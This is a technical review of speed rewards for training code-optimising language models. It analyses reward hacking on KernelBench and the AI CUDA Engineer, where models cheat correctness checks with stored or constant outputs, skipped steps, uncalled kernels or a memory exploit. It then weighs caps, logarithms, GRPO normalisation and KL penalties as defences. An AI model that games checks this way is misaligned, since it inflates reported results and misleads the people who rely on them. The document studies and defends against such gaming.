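Programs that skip part of the work fall between these extremes. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 59 KernelBench tasks, with 40 attempts at each, and used a language model to review every attempt. Some programs returned a constant or stored output, some left out a step such as adding a bias, and some computed part of the output and filled the rest with zeros. Most of the constant outputs came from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models, which produced 104 to 139 of them in each of its configurations.

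In one configuration, GPT-5.2's geometric mean speedup was 5.34 across all programs. It fell to 2.85 after the researchers removed 306 attempts (about 13%) that were exploits or only combined PyTorch's own routines.

The study also checked for physically impossible speeds. It estimated the shortest possible running time from the hardware's limits on arithmetic and on moving data:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

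The check flagged any program that ran more than 10% faster than this limit, but few exploits were that fast, probably because PyTorch itself runs far slower than the limit. Kernels at the limit would have a geometric mean speedup of 7.46 over PyTorch on these tasks, so a program that cheats to reach a speedup of 5 can still look physically possible.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known false speedups came from a search system that uses existing language models without training one. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. An updated news article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that the company later admitted the system had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologised and said the system could also find other exploits in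 the tasks.

David Ha, the company's chief executive, said the system had "cheated". According to a Nikkei Asia story summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, the real improvement was "closer to the 10% to 100% level" in preliminary results, which is a speedup ratio of 1.1 to 2.

A later review of Sakana's published kernels supports the lower range. For each of its 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* had a language model check the kernels that Sakana had marked as correct, from fastest to slowest, until it accepted one. The model examined 450 kernels and accepted 52, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.13. The 398 rejections show that the fastest entries in such an archive are a poor guide to what the system can do. They are not a fair estimate of how common exploits were, because some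 kernels only called PyTorch and a few tasks had no acceptable kernel.

### How large timing errors can get

Two identical programs should have a speedup ratio of 1. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) timed 500 such pairs with a standard benchmarking tool. The mean ratio was 1.12, the standard deviation was 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. The false speedup of 1.91 that Chambon and colleagues cite comes from this test and describes the worst cases, not a typical error.

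Random noise makes the average ratio too high as well as unreliable. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are independent timings of the same program, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{T_1}{T_2}\right] = \mathbb{E}[T_1]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T_2}\right] \ge 1$$

and the two sides are equal only if the running time never varies. An unusually short $T_2$ raises the ratio by more than an equally unusual long one lowers it.

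Picking the fastest of several programs makes the problem worse. If each program has a 5% chance of a false speedup of about 1.91, the chance that at least one program gets one is 34% in a group of eight and 56% in a group of 16. Shypula and colleagues avoided the problem by timing programs in a processor simulator, which gives the same result on every run.

A delay inflates the measured speedup more when the program is short. Suppose both programs really take time $T$, and a delay $d$ interrupts only the baseline's run. The measured ratio is then $1 + d/T$. If $T$ is 88 milliseconds, the average for the original tests that Chambon and colleagues used, a delay of 80 milliseconds gives a ratio of 1.91, which is still far from 100. The same delay gives a ratio of 801 for a GPU kernel that takes 0.1 milliseconds. If only one baseline run is delayed, averaging over 100 runs would reduce this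 to 9, and taking the median would remove the error.

This is one reason to exclude very short tasks. Tehrani and colleagues keep only training tasks whose baseline takes between 1 millisecond and 1 second. Both *CUDA-L1* and *AMDKernelVault* include safeguards against large timing errors on GPUs, but neither reports how often these errors occur.

Smaller timing errors can still make comparisons between programs unreliable. Chambon and colleagues first timed programs on the same machines that were running the training. When they repeated the measurements on unchanged code, its percentile among human solutions moved by 41.2 points on average, compared with about 3 points on isolated machines. They could not correct the local timings afterwards, because models fitted to 36,660 pairs of local and isolated times predicted the isolated times worse than the average did. Many human solutions may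 take nearly the same time, so a small change in measured time could move a program by 41 percentile points. This noise can therefore distort rewards based on rank even when it produces no extreme speedups.

### The diagonal-matrix shortcut

The 64-fold diagonal-matrix speedup in *CUDA-L1* is a good test case because the program does exactly what the task asks. If the diagonal matrix $A$ has entries $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the other matrix $B$ has $N$ rows and $M$ columns, each entry of the product is

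$$(AB)_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} A_{ik}B_{kj} = a_i B_{ij}$$

because every other term in the sum is zero. Skipping the zeros cuts the amount of arithmetic from the order of $N^2M$ to the order of $NM$.

The speedup is much smaller than $N$ because the shortcut still has to move data to and from memory. Take $N = M = 4{,}096$ and approximate published limits for the A100, the GPU that Li and colleagues used. The full product needs about 137 billion operations, which take at least 7.0 milliseconds at 19.5 trillion operations per second. The shortcut needs only 17 million multiplications, but it must read 67 megabytes and write 67 megabytes, which takes at least 0.084 milliseconds at 1.6 trillion bytes per second. These limits differ by a factor of 84, so a measured speedup of 64 is plausible.

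A check for impossible speeds could still reject this program if the speed limit is based on the arithmetic in the reference program. The A100 needs about 0.44 milliseconds to compute the full product even in its fastest half-precision mode, and the shortcut could finish in a fifth of that time. Someone has to work out how much computation the task requires before the check can be used to distinguish a better algorithm from skipped work.

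Researchers also disagree about whether such a speedup should count. Li and colleagues present it as a success. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana's follow-up paper (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports a 51-fold speedup on the same task but lists the kernel among its examples of exploits, because the reference program is needlessly slow. The kernel gives the right output for every input and really does take less time, but a competent programmer who knew that $A$ was diagonal would not have written the reference program that way.

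Other tasks have outputs that never change. Lange and colleagues give an example with a measured speedup of 123.6 times. The task runs a slow convolution and then applies softmax, which rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1. Here each set contains only one number, so the result is always 1, whatever the convolution produces. A program that outputs 1 without running the convolution is correct for every input, but its speedup does not come from a faster convolution.

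A program that returns a constant can also pass the tests without being correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task that subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with 0. If the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, a program that always returns 0 passes, but it is wrong for an input of 3. This is an exploit in the ordinary sense, and a wider range of test inputs would expose it. A wider range would not expose the softmax program, so the only remedy in that case is to remove or repair the task. Tehrani and colleagues removed tasks of this kind from the version of KernelBench they used.

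### How much of the tail comes from wasteful baselines

The final results in *CUDA-L1* still have a long tail after the repairs. The table compares the same 250 programs, trained on an A100, with three baselines.

| GPU and baseline | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, ordinary mode | 3.12 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 120 |
| A100, compiler | 2.77 | 1.14 | 1.72 | 2.55 | 69 |
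| H100, ordinary mode | 3.85 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.76 | 368 |

In the first row, the quartiles imply that the fastest quarter of the programs contributes at least 61% of the mean. The program with a speedup of 120 contributes 15%, and without it the mean would be 2.65. On the H100, a single program with a speedup of 368 contributes 38% of the mean. The mean is higher on the newer GPU but the median is lower, so the higher mean does not reflect better performance on a typical task.

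Li and colleagues also found large speedups before they rewarded speed. After supervised training alone, the model's median speedup was 1.00, but its maximum was 32.7. This suggests that a model with little skill at optimisation can achieve very large speedups on a few tasks, although an undetected exploit could produce the same pattern.

One way to test for wasteful baselines is to compare the programs with the output of PyTorch's compiler, which removes some of the waste automatically. On whole neural networks, KernelBench's third level, this comparison cut the maximum speedup from 24.9x to 8.57x and the mean from 2.96x to 1.98x. On single operations, the maximum fell only from 65.8x to 59.7x. Compilers may miss a shortcut like the diagonal one because it depends on a mathematical property of the task.

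The compiler can also be a bad baseline. The median in the table rises from 1.42 to 1.72 when the compiler is the baseline, which is possible only if compiled code was slower than ordinary mode on some tasks. In an extreme case from Lange and colleagues, a kernel for one small training task ran at 0.91 times the speed of ordinary mode on an H100 but 24.9 times the speed of the compiled version. A reward based on the compiler alone would count this slowdown as a 24.9-fold speedup. Comparing against whichever baseline is faster avoids the error, as the top level of the milestone reward in *CUDA Agent* does.

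Lange and colleagues also provide the most direct estimate of how much defective tasks matter. Their new system averaged a speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49x after they excluded tasks they considered compromised. They list 88 such tasks, 74 of them at least partly because of a wasteful baseline. If both speedups are arithmetic means over the tasks, the excluded tasks averaged 5.2x and accounted for 87% of the total gain above 1x.

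That share probably overestimates false or trivial gains. Lange and colleagues used a language model to decide which baselines were wasteful, and *KernelFoundry* (2026) found that some of the model's answers were wrong. The list of wasteful baselines includes a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a simple activation function, an ordinary sequence in a neural network. *KernelFoundry* also argues that tasks with inefficient baselines don't have to be removed, because the comparison between systems is still fair. That argument works for ranking systems that all face the same baseline, but it is weaker for training on raw ratios, where a slow baseline gives one task more weight than the others.

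### Real tails in competition programs

Large speedups are easier to believe in competitive programming, where a better algorithm can change how running time grows with the size of the input. Shypula and colleagues give the example of adding the numbers from 1 to $N$. A loop takes $N$ steps, while the formula $N(N+1)/2$ takes the same few steps for any $N$. The speedup therefore depends on the $N$ used in the tests, and a test author could raise it from 10x to 1,000x just by choosing a larger $N$.

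Their measurements show that such gains are common among human programmers. On 978 pairs of programs, the faster version by the same person was on average 3.66 times as fast as the slower one, and the fastest solution by anyone was 9.56 times as fast. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached 9.64 times with the best of 40 attempts. Timing noise can't explain these figures because they come from the simulator. The programs also had to pass a median of 104 tests per problem. The baselines were weak because they were people's early attempts, but this kind of model is meant to improve weak code.

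### What share of the tail has a known cause

When the timer is faulty, most extreme speedups on KernelBench are exploits. In *CUDA-L1*, the average gain above a ratio of 1 fell by 88%, from 17 in the first version to 2.12 in the final one, although changes in training may account for part of the drop. Once the timer works, most of the remaining extreme speedups appear to come from defective or wasteful tasks. Lange and colleagues' figure of 87% is a generous estimate of that share. The two percentages come from different systems, so multiplying them would not give the share of real gains.

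The speedups that remain after careful filtering are modest. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reports a geometric mean speedup of 3.91 for the fastest accepted kernel on each task across all its models and configurations. A cap at 3 would therefore discard some real differences on KernelBench, but it would discard few speedups near 100 that reflect skill at writing kernels. On competition programs, the same cap would discard a larger share of real improvements.

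These figures describe finished programs, usually the best one for each task, whereas a training update uses every program the model samples. A results table may omit an exploit because it appeared only once in a thousand samples, or because a final review removed it, even if it appeared in every group. To measure the extreme speedups that affect training, researchers would have to publish the code and speedup ratio of every sampled program, then find the cause of each ratio above some threshold.

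Besides repeating measurements and timing from a separate process, researchers could test the code on new inputs and sizes, which would expose stored results and constants that happen to pass. They could also time a competent programmer's version of the reference to see how much of the gain came from a wasteful baseline. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a related design, in which researchers score agents on held-out realistic tasks as well as on the measure the agents optimise. Unlike a real speedup, an exploit of the original tests usually should not carry over to the held-out tasks.

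## Whether a bounded reward stops an exploit or only slows it

Logarithms, caps, milestones and ranks all reduce the reward for a measured speedup of 100x, but none of these rewards falls as the measured speedup rises, so the exploit never gets a lower reward than an honest program. The central objection to changing the shape of the reward is therefore that training will still favour the exploit, and a transform can only change how long the model takes to learn it.

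This objection doesn't apply to a rule that changes the order of the speedups. *MusaCoder* treats a kernel with an abnormally high speedup as a hard failure, which moves the exploit from the top of its group to the bottom. But such a rule could also reject a real gain like the 64-fold diagonal-matrix shortcut. A model could also learn exploits that skip only part of the work and stay under the limit.

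### How much delay a transform buys

A simple model gives an estimate of the delay. Suppose that for one task, a language model writes only two programs: an honest one with a speedup of 1.2 and an exploit measured at 100. It writes the exploit with probability $p$. The replicator equation, which comes from population biology, describes how options with above-average payoffs spread. As *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) explains, the logarithm of an option's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Subtracting the honest program's equation from the exploit's removes the average and leaves

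$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}}$$

The exploit's log-odds grow at a rate equal to its reward lead. Going from 1% to 50% of samples raises the log-odds from −4.6 to 0, which takes 4.6 divided by the lead in units of time. One unit is the amount of training in which a lead of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.72.

The table's last column shows how long an honest program with a speedup of 1.6, also starting at 1%, takes to reach 50% against the same 1.2 program.

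| Reward | Exploit's lead | Time for the exploit | Time for the honest 1.6 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 98.8 | 0.047 | 11.5 |
| Logarithm | 4.42 | 1.04 | 16.0 |
| Ratio capped at 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| Milestones, 1.2 program one level below the other two | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Tournament rank | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Milestones, all three at the top level | 0 | never | never |

The times in a single column can mislead, because multiplying either the rewards or the learning rate by ten would cut them all to a tenth. Comparing the two columns avoids this problem. If trainers set the learning rate for each reward so that the honest improvement takes 1,000 steps, the exploit takes 4 steps under the raw ratio, 65 under the logarithm, 222 under the cap, and 1,000 under milestones or ranks.

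The model leaves out failures, detectors, other tasks and any penalty for drifting from a reference model. It also assumes that the exploit starts at 1% of samples. Starting at 0.01% would double the times calculated for the exploit.

The growth law is an approximation too. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that only some policy-gradient methods follow the replicator equation, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work linking the equation to natural-gradient learning, a method that corrects for how strongly each weight affects the output probabilities. With an ordinary gradient step on two adjustable scores, the growth rate is the reward lead multiplied by $2p(1-p)$, so the exploit spreads slowly while it is rare. Using this rate makes every time in the table about 12 times longer but leaves the comparisons between rewards unchanged. Clipping and Adam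 limit the fastest changes, so the raw ratio's 0.047 is probably the least realistic figure.

### Why the logarithm may buy no time under GRPO

The table assumes mean-centred advantages, or PPO with an accurate critic. Under GRPO, a transform may make no difference at all. Suppose a share $q$ of a group consists of exploits with reward $a$, and the rest are honest programs with a lower reward $b$. The mean is $b + q(a-b)$ and the standard deviation is $(a-b)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the advantages are

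$$\hat A_{\text{exploit}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{honest}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

The rewards $a$ and $b$ cancel. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves this for rewards of 0 and 1, and the same steps work for any two values. An exploit grouped with seven honest programs that each have a 1.2x speedup therefore gets the maximum advantage of +2.65, whether the rewards are 100 and 1.2, their logarithms, or 3 and 1.2 under a cap.

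*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the general principle that group normalisation removes any change that only multiplies the rewards by a positive constant or adds a constant to them. When the rewards take only two values, every transform that keeps those values distinct and in the same order is such a change. The same paper shows that normalisation cancels the scaling its own training method applies to pass/fail rewards, and that the scaling survives if the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

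The exploit's growth under GRPO is therefore the same for every transform that keeps the two rewards distinct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards and very large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. In the two-program model, the exploit's share then grows at a rate of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and going from 1% to 50% takes

$$2\left(\frac{\pi}{4} - \arcsin 0.1\right) = 1.37$$

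In groups of eight, the exploit takes about 2.0, because 92% of groups contain no exploit when exploits make up 1% of samples. Compared with mean-centred advantages, GRPO slows the exploit under the raw ratio but speeds it up under a one-level milestone lead, where the exploit would take 4.6 with mean-centred advantages.

Transforming the reward does matter in groups with more than two distinct rewards. In the example group, the exploit's GRPO advantage exceeds that of the 1.6 program by 3.00 under the raw ratio, 2.49 under the logarithm and 1.57 under the cap. The two programs tie under the milestones described earlier. The logarithm cuts the exploit's lead by only a sixth, and its effect should shrink further as a model improves, because failures become rarer and honest programs for the same task become more alike.

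### What a delay is good for

Slowing an exploit gives honest programs time to catch up. Suppose the model learns to write honest programs that reach the top milestone after 2 units of time. By then the exploit has grown from 1% to 6.9% of samples. It stops growing because honest programs now earn the same reward, but it stays at 6.9% until something else makes it less likely. Over the same period, it would have reached 27% under the cap and 99% under the logarithm, and it would keep growing if honest programs remained below the cap.

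A delay also gives reviewers time to notice the exploit and add a check for it. They may not read a sample of programs within four steps, but they have time for several reviews within a thousand.

Bounding the reward has a further advantage that doesn't depend on delay. It lets an imperfect check stop the exploit. Suppose a check catches a share $d$ of exploits at random and gives them the same reward as failures. The exploit stops growing when its average reward falls to the honest program's, which happens at

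$$d = \frac{r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}}}{r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{fail}}}$$

The table gives this share for an exploit measured at 100 and an honest program at 1.2.

| Reward | Share of exploits the check must catch |
|---|---|
| Raw ratio, failures 0 | 98.8% |
| Logarithm, failures −1 | 79% |
| Ratio capped at 3, failures 0 | 60% |
| Logistic reward used to train GPT-5, failures 0 | 40% |
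| Milestones of 3 and 2, failures −1 | 25% |

So a check that catches the exploit two thirds of the time would make it rarer under the cap, but not under the logarithm or the raw ratio. The same is true of GRPO with large groups, because the program with the higher average reward still has the higher average advantage after normalisation. The choice of transform can therefore determine whether a partly detected exploit spreads under GRPO, even if it wouldn't have slowed an exploit that was never detected.

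The calculation assumes that every exploit is equally likely to be caught. In practice, a check may catch one kind every time and always miss another. The missed kind then keeps its full reward advantage, and training shifts the model towards it.

### Exploit rates in training runs

*Dr. Kernel*, by Liu and colleagues, provides the clearest record of exploits during training. They capped the speedup at 3 in all their runs. Training still stalled when they turned off the check on launched kernels, so the cap was not a substitute for the check. They don't give the exploit rate for that run, so it is unclear how fast exploits spread under the cap alone.

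One of their examples shows how an exploit could satisfy a simple rule. The program contained a Triton kernel but never called it, and it skipped the real computation when PyTorch was in training mode, the default. The check therefore runs each program in both training and evaluation mode.

With the check, the exploit rate fell to 3% on KernelBench's second level. On the first level, it was 1.7% for the trained model, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model. AutoTriton's training gave no reward to code that lacked the marker declaring a Triton kernel, but the model could satisfy this rule by writing a kernel and never calling it. The two models also differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

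Tehrani and colleagues also found exploits under their bounded reward for GPT-5, although most didn't inflate the speedup ratio. Their first defence traces which functions the program refers to, starting from its entry point, and gives no reward if it finds no custom kernel. A program could still pass this check with a kernel in a branch that never runs, because the code refers to it. A second model therefore reviews each program for known exploits and can also flag unfamiliar ones. The paper gives no exploit rate with or without these defences, so it doesn't show whether the bounded reward slowed the exploits.

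In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu and colleagues report that the average reward rose from about 0.19 to more than 1.0 during training. They don't track exploits separately, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from exploits rather than real improvement. *DRTriton* and *CUDA Agent* compare speed rewards by measuring correctness and speed, which also leaves the question open. A direct test would train the same model under several reward transforms while a detector recorded exploits without penalising them.

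### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, could also restrain an exploit. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the average reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the odds between any two outputs once training has reached the optimum. For the exploit and the honest program, they are

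$$\frac{p^*_{\text{exploit}}}{p^*_{\text{honest}}} = \frac{p^{\text{ref}}_{\text{exploit}}}{p^{\text{ref}}_{\text{honest}}}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}}}{\beta}\right)$$

With a penalty, the exploit's share therefore settles below 100%. But a penalty strong enough to restrain the exploit also restrains honest improvement. The table gives the $\beta$ that stops the exploit's share at 50% when it starts at 1%, and the factor by which the odds of the honest 1.6 program over the 1.2 program can rise under that penalty.

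| Reward | Penalty needed ($\beta$) | Rise in the honest program's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 21.5 | 1.02 times |
| Logarithm | 0.96 | 1.35 times |
| Ratio capped at 3 | 0.39 | 2.8 times |
| One-level milestone lead | 0.22 | 99 times |

Under the raw ratio, a penalty this strong would prevent almost all learning about speed. Penalties can be much weaker in practice, and *AMDKernelVault* uses a coefficient of only 0.01. Its reward would be 2.9 for the exploit and 1.43 for an honest program with a 1.2x speedup. At the optimum, the exploit's odds relative to the honest program would rise by a factor of $e^{147}$, so the penalty would do almost nothing to restrain it.

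An unbounded reward can defeat the penalty in another way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a reference model whose rewards are heavy-tailed, which they define as

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(R > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0$$

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large reward falls more slowly than any exponential. If the mean of such a reward is finite, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is provably a model with mean reward above $M$ and KL divergence from the reference model below $\varepsilon$. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and the true value of the outputs is light-tailed, such a model may be no more useful than the reference model. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

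The proof works by making extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the reference model writes an exploit measured at $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and training raises this to $1/t$. The mean ratio then rises by about 1 whatever the value of $t$, but the KL divergence shrinks as $t$ grows. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, another measure of distance.

| Exploit's ratio | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
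|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.69 |

A model like this is also hard to catch. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an Alignment Forum post on the same result, points out that the model behaves like the reference model almost all the time. A reviewer who read a hundred programs would probably miss an exploit that appears once in 10,000.

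Whether the theorem applies to a speedup ratio depends on the timer. The ratio exceeds $x$ when the measured time is below $T_{\text{base}}/x$, so it is heavy-tailed if a faulty timer can produce readings arbitrarily close to zero and their probability falls only as a power of the reading. A real timer has limited resolution. If it can't measure less than a microsecond, the ratio for a 10-millisecond baseline can't exceed 10,000, so it isn't strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it can be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. An exploit that always produces a measured speedup of 100 doesn't fit this description, so the formula from *GARDO* is the better guide.

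The theorem also shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find a model with almost no divergence. They tested two learned reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, but this is little evidence about timers.

A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, according to Kwa and colleagues. Caps, milestones and ranks are bounded. The logarithm is unbounded, but it makes the reward light-tailed by turning a tail that falls as $x^{-a}$ into one that falls exponentially. The bound has to apply to each program's reward. Limiting the *average* reward instead makes the problem worse, because once the average is near its limit, the model gains most by reducing its KL divergence, and rare extreme exploits keep the average high with the least divergence.

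A bounded reward falls outside the theorem and keeps an exploit's odds finite, but it can still favour the exploit. Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors lead to good results under a weak penalty only if the errors are independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit. Exploits violate the first condition because they measure as fast by skipping the work.

Later work has changed the penalty instead of the reward. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post in the same series, points to a 2025 result by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the gap between the measured and true rewards when the two are correlated enough. That result uses the chi-squared divergence, which determines the Rényi divergence of order 2. In the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays near 0.69 as the KL divergence approaches zero, so a chi-squared penalty would still discourage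 the rarest exploits.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that Rényi penalties keep the reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed distributions. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training reward closer to a more reliable one than the KL penalty did. Their guarantees cover tails that fall at least as fast as $\exp(-(x/K)^\theta)$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$, which excludes speedup ratios with power-law tails because those tails fall more slowly. If the exploit's original probability in the table were $1/t^{1.5}$ instead of $1/t^2$, the Rényi divergence of order 2 would also shrink to zero, and only a penalty of order 3 or higher would restrain the exploit.

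## What each reward makes a model prefer, and what the comparisons show

The choice of reward transform changes the goal of training as well as the noise. Even when every measurement is correct and no program cheats, the raw speedup ratio, its logarithm, a capped ratio, a threshold and a rank can each favour a different model.

### A safe policy and a gamble

Suppose one policy always writes programs with a speedup of 4, and another writes programs with a speedup of 1 half the time and 9 the other half. The table gives each policy's average reward. The threshold reward is 1 for a program that saves more than 5% of the baseline's time and 0 otherwise. The rank reward is the tournament score when the two policies compete against each other.

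| Reward | Always 4 | 1 or 9 | Preferred policy | What the reward ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 4 | 5 | Gamble | How evenly the gains are spread |
| Natural logarithm | 1.39 | 1.10 | Safe | Whether a doubling starts from 1 or from 50 |
| Ratio capped at 3 | 3 | 2 | Safe | Every difference above 3 |
| 5% threshold | 1 | 0.5 | Safe | How far a program is from the threshold |
| Fraction of time saved | 0.75 | 0.44 | Safe | Almost all differences at high speedups |
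| Head-to-head rank | 0 | 0 | Neither | How large each win or loss is |

A model rewarded with the raw ratio prefers the gamble once its good outcome exceeds 7, and one rewarded with the logarithm prefers it once that outcome exceeds 16. Under the other rewards, no outcome is large enough, because an infinitely fast program would save 100% of the baseline's time and the gamble would therefore save at most 50% on average.

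A bounded reward can still favour the gamble. With a cap at 8 instead of 3, the gamble would average 4.5 and the safe policy 4. With a threshold at a speedup of 5, the gamble would pass half the time and the safe policy would never pass. Ranking against a fixed pool also favours the gamble if most of the pool's programs have speedups between 4 and 9.

These preferences carry over to training with mean-centred advantages, or with PPO if the critic is accurate, but GRPO can remove them. In a group of seven programs with a speedup of 4 and one from the gamble, the program from the gamble gets an advantage of +2.65 if its speedup is 9 and −2.65 if it is 1. The average is zero under both the raw ratio and the logarithm, so while the gamble is rare, GRPO favours neither option, just as with a rank reward. The raw ratio and the logarithm differ again when the gamble becomes common. In a group with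 four programs at 4, two at 1 and two at 9, the gamble's average advantage is +0.17 under the raw ratio and −0.18 under the logarithm.

### Which preference suits which use

When every kernel in a library must improve, a 9-fold gain on one does not make up for no gain on another. A threshold reward fits this use because it counts the kernels that improve, so the safe policy, which improves all of them, scores higher than the gamble, which improves half.

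The gamble is the better policy for a search that keeps only the best program. Its best program averages a speedup of 7 with two attempts and almost 9 with ten, while the safe policy stays at 4 however many attempts it gets. Rewarding the raw ratio makes a model prefer the gamble, which is right in this case, and risk-seeking objectives strengthen that preference.

For a fleet of machines, the answer depends on whether the amount of work is fixed. If 100 different jobs each take an hour with the baseline programs, the safe policy cuts the total from 100 hours to 25. The gamble cuts it only to 55.6, because half the jobs still take an hour. The reward that matches this total is the hours saved per run, multiplied by how often each program runs. Rewarding the fraction of time saved is equivalent only when the baseline programs take equally long and run equally often.

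The raw ratio fits a fleet in which each machine runs its own program continuously and all the extra output is useful. A hundred such machines would finish 400 jobs an hour under the safe policy and 500 under the gamble. Few users are in this position, so the arithmetic mean of the speedups is usually a poor guide to how much machine time a model saves.

The logarithm is a reasonable default for a general coding model whose users' workloads are unknown, because it values equal proportional gains equally.

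### Four direct comparisons

No published experiment appears to compare all five speed rewards (raw, logarithmic, capped, milestone and rank) using the same method of computing advantages. Four experiments compare some of them.

| Experiment | Speed rewards | Estimator | Test tasks | Runs per reward | Speed metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Raw ratio, milestones | PPO | 250 kernel tasks | No repeats reported | Faster rate, geometric mean |
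| Guo and colleagues | Raw ratio, three smaller powers, logarithm | DRPO | Single-operation kernels, apparently 97 | No repeats reported | Faster rate |
| *RLPF* | Running time, progress towards an expert's time | GRPO | 306 programs in six languages | One | Faster rate, share matching the expert, progress towards the expert |
| Chambon and colleagues | Running time, its logarithm, time limits, percentiles | Mean-centred GRPO | 302 competition problems | Several for some rewards | Share in the fastest 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions |

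Other work comes close. In *LEAP*, Li and colleagues rank kernels, but not by speed, and Choi and colleagues rank text. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu and colleagues give no results for other caps. Ramasubramanian and colleagues keep the raw speedup ratio and change the training objective instead.

Nobody has compared milestone rewards with a logarithm or a cap, or a rank reward with the raw speedup ratio. Guo and colleagues also compared DRPO with GRPO and found DRPO better on every measure, but they report no GRPO run with the raw ratio, so their results don't show whether the logarithm's advantage over the raw ratio depends on the estimator.

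### Metrics that resemble a reward

A model should do well on a metric that resembles its training reward, so the choice of metric can affect which reward performs best in a comparison. The table scores the example's two policies with the metrics that researchers use.

| Metric | Reward it resembles | Always 4 | 1 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup | Raw ratio | 4 | 5 |
| Geometric mean speedup | Logarithm | 4 | 3 |
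| Faster rate | Milestone | 100% | 50% |
| Progress towards an expert speedup of 9 | Time saved, with a cap | 84% | 50% |
| Share in the fastest 50% of human solutions | Percentile threshold | Depends on the humans | Depends on the humans |
| Best of many attempts | Risk-seeking objective | 4 | Almost 9 |

None of the four experiments reports the mean speedup, the metric closest to the raw ratio. They show that models trained on raw speed did badly on other metrics, but they don't test whether those models did better on the reward they were trained to maximize.

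### Would the milestone model still win?

The faster rate favours the milestone reward of Dai and colleagues, because the reward's threshold at a 5% saving is close to the metric's threshold at the baseline's speed. But the milestone model also had a higher geometric mean speedup than the raw-ratio model, and that metric resembles neither reward. The raw-ratio model did worse even though the evaluation kept the fastest correct kernel from each trajectory, which favours a policy that takes risks.

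If the logarithms of each model's speedups follow a bell curve, the published faster rate and geometric mean determine the curve's width, which allows the missing mean to be estimated. The estimated mean speedup over the compiler is about 1.6 for the raw-ratio model's correct kernels and 2.3 for the milestone model's. If the compiler's kernels took the same time on every task, the raw-ratio model's kernels would take about 3% longer in total than the compiler's, and the milestone model's would take about half as long as the compiler's. The milestone model would then be better on all three averages.

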